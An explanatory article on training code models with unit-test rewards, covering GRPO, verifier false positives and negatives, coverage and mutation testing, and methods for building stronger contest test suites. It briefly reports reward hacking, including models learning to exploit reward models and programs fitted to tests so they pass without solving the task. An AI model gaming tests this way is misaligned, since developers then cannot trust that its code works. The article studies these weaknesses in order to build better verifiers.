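# Unit tests as reward signals for code models: coverage, reliability and effects on training

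## How does a unit test become a reward?

In reinforcement learning from unit tests, a language model is trained to write code by attempting programming tasks. A computer runs each program against a set of tests and converts the outcome into a number, the reward, which is used to adjust the model. This is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check computes the reward instead of a human rater. The verifier is the system that turns the model's output into a reward. For code, it is usually a collection of tests plus the program that runs them. Developers favour this method because running a program takes few resources. However, tests check only some of what a program does, so an incorrect program can receive the reward. A correct program can also miss the reward if a test requires a detail that the task left open.

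### A test and its verdict

A unit test is a small program that runs code on a chosen input and checks the result. Take the task "Write a function `second_largest` that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list." Three unit tests for it could look like this in Python:

```python
assert second_largest([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert second_largest([10, 20]) == 10
assert second_largest([5]) is None
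```

Each `assert` line calls the function and stops with an error if the comparison fails. The three lines form a test suite, which is the full set of tests that decide whether a solution to one task passes. Training sets use tests of this form. *AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides about 16 of them for each of 89,000 programming questions.

Now consider two programs that a model might write for the task:

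```python
def second_largest(xs):        # correct
    s = sorted(set(xs))
    return s[-2] if len(s) > 1 else None

def second_largest(xs):        # wrong: keeps duplicates
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[-2] if len(s) > 1 else None
```

Both programs pass all three tests. The second is wrong because it returns 5 instead of 1 for `[5, 5, 1]`, but no test contains a repeated number. The tests execute every line of this program, so its line coverage is 100%. A third program might reasonably raise an error for `[5]`, because a list of one number has no second-largest. The task statement does not cover that case, so this program is as correct as the first, but the last test rejects it.

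| | Tests accept (reward 1) | Tests reject (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is correct** | Right verdict | False negative |
| **Program is wrong** | False positive | Right verdict |

A program counts as correct here if it does what the task description asks, even if the task's author intended something else. Tests can reject correct programs or accept wrong ones, and both errors turn up in real software. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from DVC, a tool for versioning data, whose tests rely on a private method and a private flag that the task description doesn't name, so a programmer could fix the fault properly and still fail. In another task, from the Python data analysis library pandas, a model's fix passed every original test while ignoring one of the function's arguments. Youden's index combines the two error rates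 into one number, the rate at which a verifier accepts correct programs minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of tasks. The model writes several programs for each task, choosing words with some randomness so that the attempts differ. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or 512 in all. Zeng and colleagues sampled eight programs per question.

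A sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage, then runs each program against the tests. For contest problems, the contest's own website would give the most accurate verdict, but nobody can submit thousands of programs there during a training run. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a paper on another reasoning model, describes a local substitute. It includes only problems with a clear description, a set of unit tests and a checker script, which handles things like output format and edge cases. The paper reports a strong correlation between the local results and the official verdicts.

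The tests that grade a solution are normally hidden from the model. If the model could see the three lines above, it could write a function that returns 2, 10 and `None` for those three inputs and does nothing else.

Each program now has a reward, most simply 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. What remains is to turn the rewards into a change in the model's parameters. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. Older methods trained a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect on a given task. GRPO does without a critic and compares the attempts at one task with each other. If the *G* attempts in a group have rewards *r*, the "advantage" of attempt *i* is:

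```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
```

where `std` is the standard deviation. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the model writes eight programs for the `second_largest` task. Three are correct and pass, one wrongly keeps duplicates but still passes, and four fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing program has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each failing program has −1. The program that keeps duplicates gets the same +1 as the three correct ones. If one of the four failures is the program that raised an error for `[5]`, it gets −1 even though it is correct.

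When the reward comes only at the end, as it does with tests, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token (word or fragment of a word) in an attempt. So the update makes the whole text of the duplicate-keeping program more likely, and the signal doesn't identify the missing `set()` as the error. The full GRPO objective also limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes drift from an earlier version of it, but neither adds information about whether a program is correct.

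*OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, points out that the convention for computing the standard deviation affects the estimate. Dividing by *G* − 1 instead of *G* would turn the ±1 above into about ±0.94. How evenly the group splits matters far more. If only one program in eight passes, the mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the passing program has an advantage of about +2.65, against −0.38 for each of the others. On a hard task that program may well be a false positive, and GRPO would then push the model towards it more than two and a half times as strongly as towards a passing program in the evenly split group.

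When all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the tests contribute nothing to the update. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Researchers say that such a group carries no gradient, meaning that it gives no direction in which to move the parameters. This happens often. In three training runs on software projects, Zhang and colleagues counted 3,840 groups of eight attempts, of which 2,365, or 62%, had mixed rewards; in about a fifth of all groups, every attempt failed. A test that rejects every reasonable program therefore wastes computing time and teaches the model almost nothing. But if a test rejects only some correct programs, it trains the model to favor the ones it accepts, even when the difference between them is arbitrary.

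### Partial credit

When every program in a group fails, one remedy is to reward the fraction of tests passed. With three tests, a program that passes two would earn 0.67 and one that passes only one would earn 0.33. This difference would give the group a gradient even though neither program works.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared partial credit with all-or-nothing reward, holding everything else fixed. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on contest-style problems for 768 steps, with 16 attempts per problem. They used GRPO for all three models and also tried a related algorithm on one of them. Partial credit made the signal denser: among groups with any variation in reward, 77.5% contained three or more distinct values. In the main GRPO run, the model also learned faster at first, but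 the advantage had disappeared by the end. Across the four pairings of model and algorithm, pass@1 (the share of single attempts that pass) ended between 0.3 points higher and 2.2 points lower than with all-or-nothing reward. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts passes was 1.7 to 2.3 points lower in every pairing. The test set had only 403 problems, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, and the drop at 16 attempts is the more reliable result. Neither weighting hard tests more heavily nor switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing reward after 256 steps helped.

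Li and colleagues' explanation is that passing more tests often does not mean being closer to a correct program. In one of their tasks, the program must replace each entry in a grid with the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. A brute-force program multiplied everything into an enormous integer and then divided, and it passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program was closer to the correct method but had a logical error. It passed fewer tests and so received a lower advantage.

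To see how common this was, they took 392 tasks on which no attempt had passed every test and had a language model sort the failures into near misses and dead ends. A near miss needed only a small repair, while dead ends included programs that used a different algorithm or were fitted to the tests. In 225 of the tasks (57%), partial credit raised the probability of at least one dead end and lowered that of at least one near miss. They also calculated that a single update would barely change the probability of a known full solution on these tasks. The sorting depends on a language model's judgement, but this calculation does not, and it fits the training results.

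Partial credit does not prevent false positives. The program that keeps duplicates passes all three tests and earns 1 under both schemes.

### Two kinds of task

Most of the evidence on test-based reward comes from two kinds of task, which differ in who wrote the tests and why.

Self-contained problems require a complete program written from scratch. Some require a single function, like `second_largest`; others come from programming contests and require a program that reads an input and prints an answer. The problem statement is supposed to specify the correct output for every permitted input. These problems often come with a reference solution, which is a program known to be correct. Data set makers can run the tests on it to confirm that the expected outputs are right.

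Repository tasks start from an existing software project, or repository. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard format, with 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. The model receives the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines, and an issue, which is a bug report or feature request of about 195 words that a user submitted. It answers with a patch, a set of edits to the code. The reference solution, often called the gold patch, is the change that the project's developers merged to resolve the issue. It typically edits about 33 lines.

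The tests come from the developers too. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 proposed changes and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and altered the project's test files. They ran the updated tests once without the developers' fix and once with it. Tests that failed before the fix and passed after it are called fail-to-pass tests. Each task kept in the set has at least one, and 40% have two or more. Tests that passed both times are called pass-to-pass tests and are used to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The median task has 51 of them.

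A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both groups. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that the official procedure counts a partial repair, a repair that breaks another feature, and the lack of any valid patch all as failures. In training, the same rule gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Training sets follow the format closely. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, describes a pipeline that splits a merged change into a fix patch and a test patch, restores the project to its state before the fix, and packs it into a container with a script that reports pass or fail. The pipeline accepts the script if it reports a failure on the old code and a pass on the repaired code. Zhang and colleagues object that this check proves only that the reward is attainable, not that every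 correct fix would earn it or that only correct fixes would.

The objection applies more strongly to repository tasks than to contests. A contest author writes tests for programs that strangers will submit, whereas a developer who adds a test to a project is checking one particular fix that is already written. The test may reasonably call a helper function by the name it has in that fix or require an exact error message. This works well for the project, but it causes false negatives when someone reuses the test to grade a model that has seen only the issue. SWE-bench allows models to solve an issue differently from the developers, but its tests may reject correct solutions that do.

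### From CodeRL to current practice

Before training used test results, code models mostly learned by imitation, predicting human-written programs token by token. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) argued in *CodeRL* that this ignored the most useful signal in the data, the unit tests, and that textual similarity to a reference program is a poor guide to whether a program works. Their reward had four levels: −1.0 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, −0.3 for one that failed any test and +1.0 for one that passed them all. A program that failed one test thus scored the same as one that failed every test. A critic network learned to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, and its predictions were used to assign credit to individual tokens. Slightly more than 2% of single attempts passed on APPS, a collection of hard programming problems, which is modest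 by today's standards.

*Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) again paired a test-based reward with a critic, partly because good and poor code earn the same reward if both pass the tests. The paper's example is two Fibonacci programs that differ in quality but both receive the full reward. This work did not yet include repository tasks. SWE-bench was released in 2023 to evaluate models. The 19,000 training examples released with it did not require tests, because models trained on them learned by imitating the developers' patches.

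DeepSeek's reports became more favourable to test-based rewards during 2024. In June, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), which used GRPO, warned that raw pass-or-fail feedback could be noisy because some tasks had few tests and incomplete coverage. In December, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommended rule-based checks, including test cases for problems from the practice site LeetCode, as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". The two judgements are easier to reconcile if tests, despite their gaps, seemed more reliable than the alternative, neural reward models. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* declined to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because its developers had seen models learn to exploit them in large training runs, a failure known as reward hacking.

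*DeepSeek-R1* made the recipe of GRPO plus automatic checks widely known, and others soon adopted the part that applied to code. Zeng and colleagues reported in February 2025 that 80 update steps with an all-or-nothing test reward improved a 7-billion-parameter model by over 25% on HumanEval-plus, a set of function-writing problems. By 2026 the method had spread to repository tasks, with public training collections such as SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench. By then, Zhang and colleagues were calling reinforcement learning a standard way to train coding agents, which are models that edit a project and run commands in it over many steps. *The Verification Horizon* still describes test suite results as the reward most developers consider most reliable for such tasks. It also treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, in which the model actively seeks a way to pass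 without solving the task. On that view, how well the test suites of 2024 resist exploitation depends on the model being trained, and they were never inherently resistant.

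## Why can wrong code pass every test?

A test exposes a wrong program only if its input triggers the error and its check covers the part of the result that is wrong. The `second_largest` program that kept duplicates passed because no test contained a repeated number, although the tests ran every line of it. Coverage, the most common measure software engineers use for how thorough a test suite is, misses gaps like this.

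### Coverage and mutation score

Line coverage, also called statement coverage, is the share of a program's executable lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions, such as the true and false outcomes of an `if`, that occur while the tests run. Both are 100% for this function:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
        return True
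    return False

assert is_leap(2023) is False
assert is_leap(2024) is True
```

The test on 2024 runs the first `return` and the test on 2023 runs the second. The function is still wrong for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The programmer left out that rule, and a coverage tool can't mark a missing line as untested.

It helps somewhat to measure coverage on a correct program instead, as *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) did when it assessed tests that models had written. A correct version could look like this:

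```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The same two tests run only three of the five lines in its body, which shows that no test involves a century year. But another programmer could put the whole rule in a single `return` line, and the same tests would again give 100% line coverage. In training, there is also no single program whose coverage a test writer could try to raise, because reinforcement learning runs hundreds of programs per problem, as He, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in their paper on *HARDTESTGEN*, a method for generating contest tests.

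Mutation testing measures whether tests detect small faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, and changes one detail in each, for example by replacing `<` with `>` or deleting a statement. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) defines the mutation score as the percentage of mutants that a test suite can distinguish from the original program. If the tool deletes the `year % 100` rule from the correct function, the mutant behaves like the faulty version above. Both tests still pass, so the mutant survives, which shows that the suite needs a test for that rule.

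Some mutants survive every possible test. Changing the last line to `year % 4 <= 0` has no effect, because in Python this remainder is never negative. Equivalent mutants like this one should not count against a suite, but no algorithm can identify all of them, so someone has to inspect the survivors by hand.

### Reaching a fault and detecting it

Coverage measures which code a test runs, not whether the test checks the result. A test that calls `is_leap(1900)` but ignores the answer runs the faulty code and still passes.

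Just and colleagues' data show how much it matters that tests check a program's behavior as well as run it. They collected 357 real faults from five Java projects, ran several automatic test generators on the repaired code, and checked whether the resulting tests failed on the faulty code. One generator, JCrasher, looks only for crashes. Its suites averaged nearly 48,000 tests, and 0.6% of the suites detected the fault. EvoSuite, which also records what the program does and checks for it later, averaged 68 tests per suite, and 22.3% of its suites detected the fault.

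Human-written tests have the same weakness. Just and colleagues also examined 480 tests that developers had used to expose these faults. In 258 cases (54%), the new test did not increase statement coverage in the classes that the fix changed. The older tests had already run the same lines and passed.

### How far random inputs go

The cheapest way to get more inputs is to generate them at random. If a program is wrong on a fraction *p* of inputs, and every check is right, the program passes *n* independent random tests with probability

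```
(1 − p)^n
```

A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 3 random tests with probability 0.97, 100 with probability 0.37, and 1,000 about once in 23,000 tries. With 16 tests, roughly the number per question in *AceCoder*, the probability would be 0.85 if the inputs were random. The faulty `is_leap` is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so tests on 100 random years would miss the fault almost half the time.

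These numbers depend on how the inputs are drawn. Suppose a program should report whether a string reads the same backwards, but it always answers "no". For a random string of 20 lowercase letters, the chance that "yes" is the right answer is 1 in 26^10, or about 1 in 141 trillion, so the program would pass practically any random suite of such strings. He and colleagues warn that in problems with yes-or-no answers, random inputs may all lead to the same answer.

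Slow programs can be just as hard to expose. Contest problems set a time limit, so a program that gives the right answer too late counts as wrong. He and colleagues give the example of a task about a rooted tree, in which every node except the root has one parent. Each connection has a length, and the program must add up the distances from all the nodes to the root. A fast program computes each node's distance once, as its parent's distance plus the length of the connection between them. A naive program walks from every node up to the root, so with *n* nodes at depth *d* it needs about *n* × *d* steps.

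In a randomly generated tree, the expected depth grows only with the logarithm of *n*. With 100,000 nodes and an average depth of about 12, the naive program makes about 1.2 million additions and finishes almost at once. If the tree is a chain, in which every node except the last has a single child, the same program needs about 5 billion additions and runs out of time. If a generator picks each new node's parent at random from the existing nodes, the chance of a chain is 1 in 362,880 for ten nodes and effectively zero for 100,000, so someone has to think of this case and build it deliberately.

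This matters for training because models often write programs that are too slow. Of the incorrect programs that He and colleagues collected from three language models, 30.0% failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the incorrect programs by people. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues call slow programs that pass the tests "slow positives" and treat them as a corruption of the reward separate from ordinary false positives. Models are also worse at writing tests that expose slow programs than tests that expose wrong answers. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) found this gap in all 15 models it scored. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 20.9 on slow programs and 42.0 on programs that gave wrong answers.

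### Does coverage predict fault detection?

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested whether suites with higher coverage detect more faults. They took five Java projects of 80,000 to 724,000 lines and built 31,000 suites from random subsets of the developers' own tests. For each suite they measured coverage and the share of mutants detected. Across suites of all sizes, the two were strongly correlated, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites have both more coverage and more chances to detect a mutant. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation was only low to moderate, and for the date library Joda Time it was almost zero. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted mutant detection no better than statement coverage did. They concluded that low coverage can reveal neglected code, but high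 coverage is not evidence of a good suite.

Gopinath and colleagues presented a different result at the same conference. In *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), they compared about 250 projects, using one suite per project, and found that statement coverage predicted mutant detection best. They argued that comparing across projects is closer to a developer's situation, since developers rarely choose between several suites for one program.

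Six years later, Holmes and Gopinath worked with Chen and other colleagues to try to settle the matter in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They argue that holding the number of tests fixed is misleading, because coverage and size rise together, so fixing one necessarily weakens the apparent effect of the other. Developers also don't write tests to reach a set number. For 231 real faults, they instead built test sets step by step using two methods and compared them with random sets of equal size. One method added a test only if it ran new code, and the other only if it detected a new mutant. Both methods beat random choice. Until the tests reached full coverage, choosing by coverage was at least as good as choosing by mutants. After that, coverage gave no further guidance, and the best method was to switch to mutants.

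The studies' findings therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Coverage helps identify what a poor suite lacks, but it is a poor guide to whether a suite with full coverage is enough. Test-based rewards mostly raise the second problem, since short contest programs reach full coverage after a few tests. Ye and colleagues found coverage and similar criteria ineffective for choosing tests for contest problems. The 2014 figures may even overstate how well the suites detect faults, because Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant a project's full suite missed was equivalent to the original program, which excludes from the count the faults that no available test catches.

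Mutation score is a better measure of a test suite than statement coverage, but it does not reflect every real fault. When developers in Just and colleagues' collection added a test for a real fault, the mutation score rose in 75% of cases and statement coverage in only 46%. But for 95 of the 357 faults, the new tests detected no additional mutant. For 63 of these, Just and colleagues could think of no suitable kind of small change that would have produced a mutant those tests could detect. The naive and fast tree programs also use entirely different methods, so a tool that alters one operator at a time is unlikely to turn one into the other.

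### Patches fitted to weak tests

Researchers in automated program repair encountered false positives long before language models wrote patches. Their tools tried edits to a faulty program until one passed all the tests. The best-known tool, GenProg, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects in large programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches and found correct ones for 2 of the 105 defects.

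The tests checked outputs poorly and covered too few inputs. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some tests checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the conventional signal for success, and never compared the output. Other patches gave the right output on every test input but were wrong on inputs the suite lacked. Of the 110 GenProg patches that produced the right outputs on the test inputs, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, for instance by removing a block of code or inserting an early `return`. If one test fails because of a feature and no other test needs that feature, removing it is the easiest way to pass. Some of the patches opened new security holes.

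Qi and colleagues then built a tool, Kali, that could only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, while GenProg found patches that passed for 18. When they repaired the checks, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches. The stronger tests had removed the false positives, but GenProg could not find correct repairs to replace them.

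GenProg's search resembles training with partial credit because it favored edits that passed more tests. For most of the defects, only one test failed at the start, so the score couldn't register partial progress toward a fix and gave the search no direction. GenProg also made random edits without knowledge of programming, whereas a language model starts with patterns learned from human code and will often find the real fix. But in both cases the search stops at any code that passes the tests, even if it is wrong.

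### Why a merged change has narrow tests

Suppose the faulty `is_leap` belongs to a real project and a user reports that it returns `True` for 1900. A developer adds the full century rule and one test, `assert is_leap(1900) is False`. This test is enough to catch the bug if it returns.

The same test is unreliable for checking somebody else's patch. A model could write `return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`, which is wrong for 2000 but passes the new test for 1900 and the old ones for 2023 and 2024. It could also pass by adding `if year == 1900: return False`. The developer had no reason to test for either mistake because their own patch contained neither.

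A bug fix usually comes with only one new test. In 80% of the fixes that Just and colleagues studied, exactly one test exposed the fault, and most SWE-bench tasks have a single fail-to-pass test. The project's older tests cannot show whether the bug is fixed, because they passed while it was present.

### Tests that require too much

Tests from a merged fix can also reject correct patches, as in the DVC task with its unnamed private method and flag. Imagine a report that says only that `is_leap` should raise an error for negative years, and a fix that comes with these tests:

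```python
from dates import is_leap, _check_year   # helper from the merged fix

def test_negative_year():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="year must be positive"):
        is_leap(-4)

def test_year_zero():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        is_leap(0)
```

If a model puts the check inside `is_leap`, its code has no function called `_check_year`, so the import fails and Python runs none of the tests in the file. A model that chooses the right name but writes "negative year" as its error message fails the first test. A patch that accepts the year 0 fails the second test, even though astronomers use that year and the report never mentions it. The developer didn't notice these problems because the tests had only run on the developer's own code.

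Self-contained problems rarely depend on hidden names, but their tests sometimes reject correct code for other reasons. Many problems have more than one right answer, for example when the output is a set whose elements may come in any order, and a plain text comparison accepts only the version the reference solution printed. For this reason, 25.4% of the problems in the work by He and colleagues needed a special checking function. Test generators also produce inputs that the problem statement rules out, and a correct program may crash on them.

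Adding tests affects both kinds of error. A program must pass every test to earn the full reward, so a new test can only shrink the set of accepted programs. If the test is sound, it removes wrong programs. If it is faulty or too specific, it removes correct ones as well. Suppose that a wrong program fails each test with probability 1%, and a correct program fails each test with probability 0.1% because some tests are bad:

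| Number of tests | Wrong program passes | Correct program passes | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.997 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.905 | 0.54 |
| 250 | 0.081 | 0.779 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.368 | 0.37 |

Under these assumptions, the verifier works best with around 250 tests. With 1,000, it accepts almost no wrong programs, but it also rejects nearly two thirds of the correct ones. The calculation optimistically treats failures as independent. A test that requires a name the task doesn't state rejects every patch that lacks the name, however many times the model tries.

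Extra tests can catch more wrong programs while rejecting few additional correct ones, if their expected results are reliable. He et al. took the expected results from human-written solutions that agreed with each other. For programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model, adding more kinds of test input raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 42% to 79%, and lowered the share of correct programs that were accepted from 92.3% to 91.7%. A repository task usually comes with one known fix. Without another correct solution for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a new test checks what the issue requires or only how that fix works.

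## How are stronger tests built for self-contained programming problems?

A test for a contest problem needs an input and a way to judge the output. The makers of training sets often start with few of either, because sites such as Codeforces and LeetCode publish their problems but keep their tests private. They do have many programs that people submitted to these sites, along with the official verdicts. Correct submissions can compute the expected outputs, and running all the submissions can show how well a finished test suite separates correct programs from incorrect ones. It is harder to find inputs that obey the problem's rules and also make wrong programs fail.

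### Changing existing inputs

DeepMind used a script to generate extra tests for CodeContests, the training set for its contest programming model AlphaCode. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes how the script altered existing inputs by flipping bits, raising or lowering integers, and swapping or changing characters. DeepMind then ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and checked that all 30 produced the same output. DeepMind estimated that the extra tests and some filtering reduced the false positive rate (here, the share of accepted programs that were wrong) from 62% to 4%.

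The 4% excludes programs that gave right answers but were too slow for the contests' own tests. He and colleagues put these at 46% of accepted programs. Mutation does little to catch them, because changing one number in an input of ten doesn't make the input any longer.

Mutation can also produce inputs that break the problem's rules. Suppose a task asks for an order in which to do a set of jobs, some of which depend on others. If a mutation makes two jobs depend on each other, no valid order exists. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked all 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests and found that only 67.1% were legal.

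Wang and colleagues also ran the tests on real programs. For each of 10,166 problems, they drew up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect human submissions, 1.72 million in all. On more than 4,000 problems, the CodeContests tests accepted at most a tenth of the correct programs. They traced this to the illegal inputs and to problems with several right answers, for which CodeContests stored only one. The check with 30 solutions could not rule out illegal inputs, because 30 programs can give the same meaningless output on an input that crashes another correct program.

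Liu, Xia and colleagues used a more careful kind of mutation in EvalPlus (2023), which adds tests to HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short function-writing problems. A language model first reads the reference solution and writes seed inputs. A program then changes the seeds but keeps their types, so a list of integers stays a list of integers. For `second_largest`, the seed `[3, 1, 2]` might become `[3, 3, 2]`, which exposes the program that keeps duplicates. The expected outputs come from the reference solution, which the EvalPlus team corrected where it was faulty. A last step looks for a smaller set of tests that catches the same errors, to save running time.

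Scores fall when these tests replace the originals. Ye and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B, a general 7-billion-parameter model, scored 57.9% on HumanEval and 50.6% on HumanEval+, the extended version. Its MBPP score fell from 74.9% to 62.9% with the extended tests. A version trained for code and instruction following lost less on HumanEval (88.4% to 84.1%) but about as much on MBPP (83.5% to 71.7%). The official plus score counts only programs that pass both the original and the extra tests, so by that standard, about one in eight of Qwen2.5-7B's HumanEval programs that passed the original tests failed an extra one.

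The extra tests in MBPP+ can be wrong, so some of those programs may have been correct. MBPP has an average of 3.1 tests per task and MBPP+ has 105.4. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) points to the project's public list of reported faults, which includes wrong tests and wrong reference solutions for individual MBPP+ tasks. Zhang also audited 2,821 cases in which a small model's program passed the original MBPP tests but failed the MBPP+ tests, and confirmed a real error in 47.6% of them (95% interval 36% to 61%). Failing only the MBPP+ tests is therefore weak evidence that a program is wrong. The two sets have no test in common on 313 of 378 tasks, so running only the MBPP+ tests may miss errors that the original tests would catch.

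### Programs that generate inputs

Contest problems have stricter rules than HumanEval and need much larger inputs. For TACO, a training set of about 26,000 contest problems, a language model wrote the test inputs directly. Inputs written this way may break a problem's rules, and a model can't write out a graph with a million nodes.

Wang and colleagues instead have a model write a program that generates the inputs. The model first lists the rules for the input and considers what mistakes contestants are likely to make. It then writes the generator and about 20 commands to run it, each with different settings for properties such as the size and shape of the data. A known correct solution computes the expected outputs. The random seed depends on the text of the command, so the same command always produces the same test, and adding a meaningless label produces a new one. Running every command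 once gives an average of 25 tests per problem, and running each one five times, using labels to change the seed, gives 98.

A second model writes a validator, a program that checks whether an input follows every rule in the problem statement. If an input fails, the validator reports which rule it breaks and, where possible, on which line. The first model uses the report to revise its generator, and the cycle repeats until every input passes.

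Validators can be faulty too. Wang and colleagues run each one on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which should be legal. This catches validators that crash or reject ordinary inputs, but not those that don't enforce a rule, because the samples already obey it. People make similar mistakes. A problem at the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, had an incorrect test.

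Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, found two faulty validators in CodeContests+, one too strict and one too lax. The first was for a problem about blocks of memory of size 2^b, where b may be 0. It required b to be at least 1, so no test contained a block of size 1, and a program that mishandles such blocks could pass, which would be a false positive. The second was for a problem with up to 2,000 people and at most 100,000 friendships among them. It allowed a friendship between every pair, or about 2 million, so a correct program designed for the stated limit could run out of time, which would be a false negative.

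### Judging the output

Problems with several right answers need a checker, a program that reads the input and the output and tests whether the output is acceptable. For the job problem, it would confirm that every job appears once and comes after the jobs it depends on. Storing all the right answers instead would be impractical, because 20 jobs that don't depend on each other have 20! valid orders, or about 2.4 quintillion.

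In CodeContests+, a model decides whether a problem has several right answers. If it has only one, the model picks a ready-made checker, such as one that tolerates small rounding differences in decimals or ignores the case of "YES" and "NO". If it has several, the model writes its own. Wang and colleagues test the checker on the sample outputs in the problem statement and send it back for revision if it rejects them. They found that faulty checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers.

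Some checkers instead accept incorrect outputs. In one problem, the program must split a phone number into groups of two or three digits separated by hyphens. The checker that Shi and colleagues examined split the output at the hyphens and inspected the groups, so it could accept an output with a stray hyphen at the end.

Before any tests are written, a model looks for faults in the validator and the checker. It gives the validator illegal inputs that look legal and legal inputs that look odd, and it gives the checker wrong answers in the right format and correct answers that are unusual. When either program misjudges one of these, the model rewrites that program. A second model reviews the answers that the first one labels correct, so that the checker isn't rewritten to accept wrong answers. Experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems where answers are difficult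 to judge.

On 1,000 problems with special checkers, these repairs raised the share of correct programs that CodeContests+ accepted from 95.3% to 96.6%, and the share of wrong programs that it rejected from 82.2% to 84.0%. Repairing the validators alone had lowered the rejection rate to 82.1%, because some wrong programs had been failing only because they received illegal inputs. The original rate therefore slightly overstated how well the suite caught wrong programs.

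CodeContests+ leaves out interactive problems, in which the submitted program exchanges messages with the judge. *AutoCode* (2025) describes a similar system that handles these problems with an interactor, a program that exchanges messages with the submitted program and then gives the verdict.

Expected outputs can also come from a program verified against a formal specification, a precise mathematical statement of what counts as a correct answer. The benchmark *VeriContest* (2026) uses this method and has an average of 246.4 such tests per problem. But a specification can have gaps too. One problem asks for two positions in a list, and its original specification allowed impossible positions such as −9 and −8. The benchmark revealed this gap by including deliberately wrong outputs that a complete specification should reject.

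### Aiming at particular mistakes

To catch errors that random inputs miss, the data set HardTests, which He and colleagues built with HARDTESTGEN, combines several sources of inputs for its 26,600 problems:

- A language model directly writes 10 small inputs that resemble the samples.
- A generator program produces 20 random inputs within the permitted ranges. If the answer falls into categories such as "yes" and "no", the model instead writes a separate generator for each category and runs each one 10 times.
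- For "hacking" inputs, the model describes several flawed solutions, such as a brute-force search, and works out when they would fail or take too long. It then writes a generator for each of these situations. For the rooted tree problem, a generator of this kind could build the long chain that exposes the naive program.

A validator first removes illegal inputs, then up to eight human-written solutions run on the rest. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, their shared outputs become the expected outputs. The process costs about 23 cents per problem in model fees, but it requires known solutions, and only 68% of the problems that He and colleagues collected had them.

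Ye and colleagues use a similar sequence of validator, generator and reference solution in *Themis*, then reduce the number of tests so that training takes less compute. They have models of different sizes imitate programmers of different skill. A simulated novice might write a program whose running time grows with the square of the input size, where an expert would write a fast one. They select tests that catch the wrong programs these models write, add the longest and shortest inputs, and choose the rest at random.

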